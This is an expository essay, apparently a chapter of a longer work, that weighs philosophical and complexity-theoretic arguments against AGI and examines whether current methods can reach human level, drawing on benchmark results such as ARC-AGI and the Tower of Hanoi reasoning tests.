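In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) had already made the testable claim that AGI requires mastery of human dialogue, and that computers could achieve this only in highly restricted contexts. Each remark in a conversation changes the context for the next, and the speakers' intentions change as they talk. After a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so no collection of examples could represent them all.

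In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument and applied it to language models. They regard such a model as a very long equation fitted to samples of text. In *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), they explain that its answers can be very convincing when a question resembles the training text. When it doesn't, the model may invent things, such as entire valleys in Switzerland. They therefore count ChatGPT as narrow AI with an unusually large repertoire. The new edition also has a chapter on the limits of physics and discusses practical know-how, for which they think nobody could ever supply the training data.

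Their statistical argument is that training guarantees good performance only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that both vary in the same ways and proportions. Human life keeps changing, so no such guarantee is possible. This is correct, but a system can work well without a guarantee, as people do. For example, in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network that learned from past weather, beat the leading conventional forecast on most measures up to ten days ahead.

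The number of possible conversations is also weak evidence, since a network that has learned a general pattern doesn't need an example of every case. Language models have also become much better at conversation than one would expect from the 2019 paper. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to act like a particular kind of human, then had judges chat for five minutes with both the model and a person. The judges picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Success in five minutes of small talk doesn't amount to mastery of conversation, though small talk isn't a highly restricted context.

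Landgrebe and Smith distrust evidence from tests, with some reason. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed in a popular programming test. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Some of the flaws made the test reject correct solutions, which would make models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not prove their thesis, but they predict that tests whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of training will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data. The open mathematical problems that models have solved come close to such a test, because no model can have memorised a proof that nobody had found.

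### Coping with a complex world

Simon finds two separate arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. One is about the world that an intelligent machine would have to deal with:

1. The world contains complex systems, such as markets and the weather, that no computer can model adequately, meaning accurately enough for the purpose.
2. People cope with these systems.
3. If people's brains were computers, they could cope only by modelling these systems adequately.
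4. So people's brains are not computers.

He replies that "cope" can mean two things. If it means having the control that accurate models would provide, people don't cope. They can't know whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both sunscreen and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. If coping only means getting by with rough rules, computers can use rough rules too. Computer models, although imperfect, are arguably the best means people have of coping with hurricanes.

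Landgrebe and Smith agreed that this argument is flawed but replied that it was Simon's argument and that they had not made it in their book. Simon had found it mainly in a 2021 article of theirs. They also objected that humans, unlike other animals, can apply their intelligence to any subject.

Yet Landgrebe and Smith rely on something similar. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and add, "That is what we call intelligence." Simon's question applies here too. If an adequate response is one about as good as a sensible person's, they haven't shown that it requires anything a computer lacks.

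### Emulating a complex brain

The other argument is that the brain itself is too complex to model, so no computer can reproduce it, regardless of how well people cope with the weather. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes two meanings of "reproduce" (Rapaport, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, 2023). A program simulates a person's behaviour if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever method. It emulates that behaviour if it also goes through the same steps. For example, two programs can sort a list of names into the same order by different methods, so each simulates the other without emulating it.

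Simon makes a different distinction, between copying an individual and making a new member of its type. No model can predict weeks in advance which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate an invented hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a computer might produce the kinds of decisions that intelligent people make even if it can't predict what any actual person will decide.

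The new member doesn't have to be a perfect imitation of a human either. Simon gives the example of the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. Hip-hop producers used it anyway, and their music sounded different but was no less musical. He admits that this doesn't prove a computer can be intelligent, only that the impossibility of copying someone's brain wouldn't rule it out.

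A defender could say that intelligence depends on complexity itself, so a machine without the seven marks could never be intelligent. Simon answers that computers can run systems with many of these marks. In the Game of Life, for example, simple rules for turning squares on and off produce intricate patterns that are hard to predict. A neural network also changes constantly during training. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs may mimic some of the output of a complex system but are not complex systems themselves. Similarly, they say that ChatGPT may mimic some of the output of human intelligence but does not have that intelligence. But their own definition of AGI includes any machine that copes with the world's problems about as well as people do, so a machine could qualify by its output alone.

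Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not help, because it could not predict an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated can't predict it either. With a camera and a microphone, the simulation could react to events as they happened, just as the person does.

### Unknown or impossible?

Rapaport accuses Landgrebe and Smith of moving from "nobody knows how to model complex systems" to "nobody could". They go through the existing kinds of mathematical model and argue that each is inadequate, but somebody could still invent an adequate one. As an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, they give Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing's proof covers all programs, including those that nobody has written yet, and Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof.

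In the University at Buffalo's press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would require a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus, but their descendants invented it.

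In their reply to him, Landgrebe and Smith traced the limit to human biology. They wrote that people's mathematical abilities extend only to regularities, while complex systems behave irregularly. They may be right, but this is a conjecture about human brains, and it doesn't support their claim that mathematics alone makes AGI impossible.

### Does an artificial equal need a model of the brain?

Rapaport also thinks they set the standard too high. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but no human driver is. They count a failure to understand a pun or respond to a cry for help as evidence against machines, but people fail in these ways too. He adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful, since an animal that paid attention to everything could never act.

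Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not depend on perfect emulation. They wrote that nobody knows how to emulate, "at any level of exactness", even a parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. But elsewhere they describe weather forecasts and language models as partial models of complex systems, and they don't show that a partial model of the mind could never be good enough to match a person.

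The second premise, that engineers need a predictive model of the brain, fails. Landgrebe and Smith defend it by saying that engineers can build something to a specification only with a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But engineers built steam engines for about a century before physicists began to explain how heat does work. Landgrebe himself compares the method behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its designers tried different arrangements until one worked. Chess programs beat grandmasters without containing a model of a grandmaster's brain. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

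A defender could save the second premise by defining a "model" more loosely, as any program that performs cognitive tasks about as well as people do. A machine that matched humans would then need a model by definition. But the third premise would lose its support, because chaos and non-ergodicity prevent exact long-range prediction of a system but not competent behaviour. The argument seems to work only if "model" means a detailed prediction of the brain in one premise and a capable program in the other.

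The limits on prediction still matter for the singularity because they apply to machines of any intelligence. A machine far more intelligent than people could not predict the hour of rain a month ahead, and it would also have to plan for surprises in markets and wars. These limits count against the idea of a superintelligence that foresees everything, but not against one that designs better machines or reacts faster than people.

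*Your Book Review* (2023), published anonymously on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that complexity may be a better argument against making intelligent machines safe than against making them at all. People often build things they don't understand, but they can't give formal guarantees about how those things will behave. This conclusion would undermine the reassurance in the reviewed book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

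### Copying a particular mind

The argument is strongest against uploading, the idea of copying a person's brain into a computer so that she can live on there. Landgrebe and Smith reject this hope of digital immortality along with AGI. Simon's main reply doesn't apply here, because a new member of the type wouldn't help someone who wants to survive.

Brains are hard to copy. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer points out that scientists have mapped all the connections of a roundworm with only 302 neurons and still can't model its behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues had partial success with a larger brain. They used the wiring diagram of a fruit fly to build a computer model with more than 125,000 neurons, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. The model is still very far from a copy of an individual fly, including whatever that fly has learned.

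But an upload might not have to be exact. Simon notes that something can remain the same individual while its qualities change, as people's do throughout their lives. Chaos might make the upload decide a difficult question differently from the original person, but a different breakfast might also have changed her decision. The exact state of her brain can't be essential to her survival, because it changes from moment to moment and she survives sleep, fever and anaesthesia.

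An upload would have to preserve at least the person's memories and character, and nobody knows how much detail that requires. If recording the type and strength of each connection between neurons is enough, the task is enormous but finite. If the state of every molecule matters, Landgrebe and Smith are almost certainly right that nobody will ever obtain the data.

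## The claimed proof that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, but they have no theorem that covers every possible program. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and four co-authors claim to have one, though for a different conclusion, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, and even that a computer could run it quickly. But they deny that anyone could find the right program by training a machine on human behaviour, because the training would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

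### Hard problems and reductions

Suppose a host wants to invite as many of her acquaintances as possible to a party, but never two people who have quarrelled. The obvious method is to check every possible guest list. Each additional acquaintance doubles the number of lists, since every old list has a version with the new person and a version without. The table shows how long this takes on a computer that checks a billion lists per second. For comparison, the last column gives the time for a method whose number of steps is the cube of the number of people.

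| Acquaintances | Possible guest lists | Time to check them all | Time for the cubic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10^9 | 1 second | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 60 | about 10^18 | 37 years | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 90 | about 10^27 | 39 billion years | 0.7 milliseconds |

With the first method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more people in the same time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. Faster methods exist for the party problem, but all known methods still take exponential time on the hardest cases.

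The party problem is "NP-hard", meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method in decades of searching, so most computer scientists assume that none exists, though nobody has proved it. They write this assumption as P ≠ NP.

The usual way to show that a new problem is hard is a reduction. Suppose a television producer wants the largest group of people who have all quarrelled with one another. If he had a fast method, the host could use it to solve her own problem. She would alter her records to mark every pair on good terms as having quarrelled, and every pair who had quarrelled as on good terms. The method would then find the largest group who are actually all on good terms. Since the host's problem is hard, the producer's must be too.

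A reduction shows that a problem is hard in general, but some cases may still be easy. If the host's acquaintances live in a row on one street, and each has quarrelled only with the people next door, she can simply invite every second person.

### The idealised engineer

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves roughly as people do. Unlike real engineers, Ingenia can collect error-free, unbiased examples of what people do in different situations, and can freely use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

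To make this precise, they describe each situation s as a string of n zeros and ones. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that for a randomly chosen situation

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. This margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't need to find such a program on every attempt, and the probability of finding one may shrink in the same way.

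This is a very low standard. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might show four of them, random guessing succeeds 0.39 percent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that succeeds 0.41 percent of the time would meet the standard. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task "AI-by-Learning" and argue that if it is intractable for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

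### The proof

The proof reduces another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to AI-by-Learning. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a box displays a string of zeros and ones and then turns a light on or leaves it off. Someone guarantees that either a short, fast program can predict the light perfectly, or no short program can predict it noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these possibilities apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. A rule can be easy to use but very hard to find. In the same way, a message in a good cipher looks like noise to anyone without the key, but a program with the key can decode it immediately.

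The reduction then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Let M learn from the box, with the strings as situations and the light as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on new strings from the box.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. Even if M succeeds in only 1 run out of 100, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1 percent.
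5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists, because the guarantee leaves no other possibility. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, since M would have found something better than chance.
6. This would be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. If that problem is intractable, M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the Ingenia Theorem. It depends on an unproved assumption, a stronger form of P ≠ NP that also covers methods using random numbers. Guerzhoy notes that arguments of this kind depend on unproved assumptions, though few computer scientists would object to this one.

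### Decoys

Engineers built every existing AI system in months or years. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that none of these systems can have solved AI-by-Learning, and that any built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which resemble human minds but fall far short of them. They expect such systems to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve. They also rule out building language, reasoning and perception separately and then combining them, because that would be a fast way to build the whole, which they claim is impossible.

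Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system that seems human-like has not faced a strict enough test. That would follow if their theorem applied to human behaviour, but without the theorem, the same reasoning would protect their view from any evidence. They also write that existing systems don't meet even the low standard in the formal problem. Yet a language model that predicts the next word of a text is predicting what a person did in a particular situation. A random guess among tens of thousands of words would almost never be right, and in 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models predicted the next word better than people did.

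Van Rooij and Guest restated the result for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they say that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. Their preprint said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour in any reliable way, though they accepted in a footnote that AI may mimic people on well-defined tasks. The published article says only that AI systems "cannot realistically" do so in a reliable way that extends across domains. With these qualifications, success at predicting words no longer contradicts their claim. But domains are not part of the formal problem, so the theorem gives no reason to limit the claim to performance across domains.

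The formal problem also measures resemblance to people rather than ability. Under its definition, a chess program that plays a winning move no human would consider is wrong in that position. A human-level machine only has to do as well as people, so even a correct proof that machines can't learn to resemble people would leave open whether they could match or surpass human ability.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary behaviour

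The most serious problem is the step from the box to human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024), which later appeared in the same journal as the theorem, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use one symbol for two things. When they introduce AI-by-Learning, the symbol stands for the distribution of human behaviour, meaning which situations arise and how people respond. In the proof, it stands for any distribution, including whatever the box produces.

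A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the box, just as the host's method for a street of quarrelling neighbours would fail on other lists of acquaintances. The proof correctly shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are too hard to learn. To show that human behaviour is one of them, van Rooij and colleagues would need to add a premise about people, because the proof doesn't contain one.

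Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would work with "image recognition" in place of "human-like behaviour". It would then show that a machine can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image-recognition systems. But in 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had the correct label among its first five guesses for about 85 percent of the test images. With a thousand possible labels, five random guesses would include the correct one 0.5 percent of the time.

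A defender could correctly answer that these photographs have a limited size, while the theorem is about what happens as situations get more complicated. But the situations people face have a limited size too, and the theorem doesn't give the size at which learning becomes impractical. For example, a running time proportional to 1.001^n grows exponentially but doubles only when n increases by about 700.

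Problems that are NP-hard in general can also often be solved in practice. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one existed. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has a procedure guaranteed to produce AGI, and Guerzhoy agrees that AGI has not been proved inevitable, but engineers often succeed without a guarantee.

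The 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That description is accurate, but the lack of additional assumptions is the gap in the argument. People know a great deal about what human minds are like, and an assumption based on that knowledge might make the problem much easier.

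### Could a better proof work?

Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured, so the theorem can't be defended by saying that behaviour is varied enough to be almost arbitrary. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, for instance, and the scenes people look at consist of objects with edges and surfaces rather than random dots. A learning method can use such regularities, but the box in the proof may have none that a fast method could find.

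A more promising idea starts from the fact that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, given enough time. Human behaviour would then include some functions that are too hard to learn. Guerzhoy gives the example of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key that she uses only once. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict what she writes, so the machine's failure wouldn't show that it was below human level. If the training data included her intermediate steps, or a computer program for her method, the task might become easy. A proof along these lines would have to show that people can learn something from one another that machines can't learn from people.

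Such a proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Without one, a mathematician can't prove that a known hard problem reduces to learning that behaviour, although experiments might provide evidence that it is hard to learn.

Finally, a better proof would have to account for "inductive biases", the assumptions built into a learning system before training. A convolutional network, for example, looks for the same patterns in every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each corner. This bias helps with photographs but would be useless for random dots. Guerzhoy doesn't count the neglect of such biases as a separate error in the original proof. Ingenia may use a method with any bias, but no bias helps with every possible distribution. A proof about human behaviour in particular would have to show that no bias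 suits that behaviour well enough, or that engineers could never find one that does.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy sorts objections to language models into five kinds. The table uses his examples and adds a last column showing what each claim would rule out if true, which matters more for the singularity.

| Claim about human-level language | Example | What it would exclude |
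|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable: no program can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem | All computer programs, but not machines that use non-computable physics |
| Intractable: a program would need unrealistic time or memory | Fodor's argument from the frame problem | All programs on realistic computers |
| Unlearnable: no realistic amount of data leads to the right program | The Ingenia Theorem | Training on data, but not other ways of building a program |
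| Not representable: a language model can't contain the right program | The comparison with "stochastic parrots" | Language models, but not other designs |
| Category error: producing language is not a computational process | Bender and Koller's claim about meaning | All programs if the claim is about performance, none if it is only about meaning |

Guerzhoy separates claims that something is impossible, which need a proof, from claims that it may be impossible, which are conjectures. He puts Fodor's argument among the conjectures. Fodor held that human-level thinking requires solving the frame problem, which is to work out what is relevant. That problem is intractable in general, but people don't solve it perfectly either, so a machine might match them with methods that usually work.

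Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of objections are claims about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun says that language models lack a model of how the world works, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl says that they can't reason about what would happen if someone intervened. In theory, a large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so both objections are about whether training on text will produce the ones that LeCun and Pearl say are missing. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could find the equations for a brain is also closest to a claim about learning. Claims about learning are easier to test than the other objections, because researchers can train a system and see what it learns.

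### Evolution and childhood

Evolution produced human intelligence by a physical process, and Guerzhoy uses this against general claims of intractability. He argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for every physical process, then either P = NP, and problems that seem hard are easy, or human intelligence is an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP, though unpopular, is more reasonable than believing in the accident.

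A third possibility is that evolution solved a fairly easy case. Intractability describes how the difficulty of a whole family of problems grows with their size, but evolution solved only one problem of one size. Human intelligence could therefore have evolved without extraordinary luck even if P ≠ NP. But this doesn't help the sceptic, because if evolution had an easy case, engineers may have one too.

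Evolution is unlikely to have succeeded by blind search. In 2023 Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated that at most about 10^40 cells have ever lived on Earth. If each had been an independent random trial, there would have been only as many trials as there are combinations of about 133 yes-or-no choices. Kurzweil estimates that the design information in the human genome amounts to hundreds of millions of such choices. Many different genomes would presumably produce an intelligent animal, so these figures don't give the odds of success. But they suggest that evolution made progress through small changes that each brought some advantage, which is possible only if the problem has a structure that a search can exploit.

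A sceptic can still argue that human intelligence evolved by luck, since, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, any intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Crows and octopuses weaken this argument. Both solve unfamiliar problems, and their ancestors separated from ours long ago, more than 300 million years for crows and more than 500 million for octopuses. People would exist whether or not these animals were clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain the animals' abilities. Those abilities suggest that a good deal of intelligence evolves without extraordinary luck, though they don't show how rare the last step to human language was.

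Some of the researchers behind the Ingenia Theorem had argued in 2020 that using evolution to explain how minds work so fast may only move the intractable problem into the evolutionary past. But evolution did produce human minds, so if a mathematical model implies that it couldn't have done so in the time available, the model most likely covers many cases harder than the one evolution faced.

Evolution counts against the statement by van Rooij and colleagues that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", because that statement covers every way of creating them. Their formal problem covers only learning from data. Evolution doesn't refute the narrower claim that machines can't learn human-level intelligence from examples of human behaviour, because it didn't learn from such examples.

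Children are a better test of the narrower claim. A child learns to behave like other people in less than twenty years by watching them, listening to them and trying things herself. Billions of children have done this, so luck can't explain it. If no method could learn human behaviour in a realistic time, these children would all have failed.

A defender of the proof could answer that children begin with brains that evolution has prepared for the task. That is true, but it means that human behaviour is learnable with the right inductive biases, and that these biases can fit into a genome. Engineers have not found equally good biases, but so far they have made up for much of the difference with more data and computing. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while developers train large language models on trillions.

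## Whether present methods can reach human level

Children reach human-level intelligence by learning, but this doesn't show that engineers have found a way for machines to do the same. Many AI researchers expect machines to match people one day but doubt that large language models will get there by "scaling", or training similar networks with more data and computing power. If they are right, the progress of today's systems is a poor guide to when a singularity might come.

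Three well-known holders of this view are Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. LeCun and Marcus both say the problem is the method. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He also said that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge, though not in the next three years. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported that Marcus told a conference in December 2025 that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, but that AGI could.

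### World models

LeCun thinks language has turned out to be easy for machines. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he says predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most of the real world is much less predictable. A system that acts in the world must predict the results of its own actions. LeCun calls the part that does this a world model. It predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action, so the system can compare several actions before acting.

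LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds such models with a method called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A program that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's method first reduces each observation to a compact summary, which can omit unpredictable details, and then learns to predict the next summary. In 2025 a team at Meta, where he then worked, trained such a model on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple robot-arm movements, such as picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere, in laboratories it had never seen. The result is promising, but the method has so far achieved much less than language models.

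Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports that LeCun also compares how much data models and children receive. A language model might train on 20 trillion pieces of words at about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes per second, the child has received about 115 terabytes in that time. By this count, the child has learned from more data than the model.

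Counting the bytes of a child's visual input exaggerates how much she can learn from it, because each moment of vision mostly repeats the last. People blind from birth also become fully intelligent without any of this data. The child's real advantage may be that she can experiment, but robots can do that too. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. That claim is hard to test on today's best systems because they also learn from images and from practice using computers.

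### Reliability on unfamiliar problems

Marcus's main objection is that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training data and badly on others, a problem researchers call distribution shift. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (2025), Marcus says he has been writing about this weakness for nearly thirty years. He wants engineers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

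Mitchell makes a related case in her June 2026 essay *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. A person who can solve difficult mathematical problems can almost always solve easy ones, but a language model may fail at a simple problem just after solving a hard one. This unevenness is usually called "jagged intelligence."

One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Accuracy fell by between 17.5 and 65.7 percent across the models tested. It fell least for o1-preview, an early "reasoning model" (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers).

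Even rare mistakes matter in long tasks. LeCun has argued that if a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37 percent of the time. This estimate assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. People also make many mistakes in long calculations, but they check their work. A machine that can recognise its own mistakes can do the same, so compounding errors do not set a limit on language models in general. They can still make a system that seems almost perfect in short tests unusable for a week's work.

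### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 another group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the most widely discussed evidence against reasoning models. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

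"The Illusion of Thinking" reported that ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain level of difficulty both kinds failed completely. Near that level, reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Marcus took the paper as confirmation that reasoning models had not solved distribution shift.

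A stack of d disks needs at least 2^d − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of a perfect answer. The table's last column gives the chance of a perfect answer for someone who makes, on average, one uncorrected mistake per thousand moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

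A sudden collapse can therefore result from a small, constant error rate, even if the solver understands the puzzle perfectly.

Alex Lawsen of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy raised further objections in a reply he wrote partly as a joke, with the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some models had written that they were stopping to save space. Some of the harder versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, yet the models were marked wrong for not finding one. When he asked the models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote it correctly.

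These objections explain only some of the failures. The models began to fail at around eight disks, well before they ran out of space. The program is also in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. A Spanish group repeated the experiments in July 2025 and found that models still struggled with about eight disks, even when they solved the puzzle in stages. But the group also found that models could solve river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers once it removed the impossible versions.

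In response to the remark that people would also fail at the Tower of Hanoi, Marcus pointed out that a computer program had solved it in 1957. He thinks a general intelligence should be at least as reliable as that program. This is a sensible requirement for a useful machine, but it is stricter than requiring human-level performance.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to complete the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy, asked it for only one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. The Apple results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not carry out a long procedure in one continuous answer, but they don't show that systems built from language models can't carry one out. What these systems can do matters more for forecasts, because developers now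 routinely add memory, tools and checks to language models.

### Tests that scaling was not supposed to solve

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, to reward learning something new instead of remembering training data. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, now runs this test and two successors.

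| Test | Human result | AI at or near release | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 64% on average, in one study | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025), harder grids | about 60% on average | below 5% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), games without instructions | people can solve every game | below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
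| Humanity's Last Exam (2025), specialist questions | no overall score | below 10% | 56.8% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| OSWorld (2024), tasks on a computer | 72% | 12% | 75% on a corrected version (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |

The history of ARC-AGI-1 gives some support to sceptics about scaling. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, yet their scores on the benchmark rose only from zero to about 5 percent. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. Chollet had been right that larger models of the same kind would not be enough. But developers took only a few years to find what was missing, and they added it to language models rather than replacing them.

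ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions the player needs. In spring 2026 the best models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI had complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did three times as well when it could keep its hidden reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize's second harness allows both. ARC Prize's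 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a more serious charge, that the record score relied on heavy prompt optimisation. But according to ARC Prize, the second harness changes what the model can remember and gives it no hints about the games. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the second harness seems fairer for comparing models with people. The standard one is better for comparing companies' models.

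With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, and it admits it was wrong. Astra also invented a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game and used it to plan. This is a world model in LeCun's sense, although the games are far simpler than a real environment such as a kitchen.

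Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the notation "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. The notation supports his view that symbols are useful. OpenAI has published too little about how Astra works to tell whether it also supports his view that engineers have to build them in. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

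High scores on the other tests warrant more caution. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, so no single person could do well on all of it. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that published evidence contradicted about 29 percent of the official answers it checked in chemistry and biology. Anthropic, which makes Claude, noted that Mythos Preview may have done better on the exam because it had memorised some questions. The exam's creators had warned from the start that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI.

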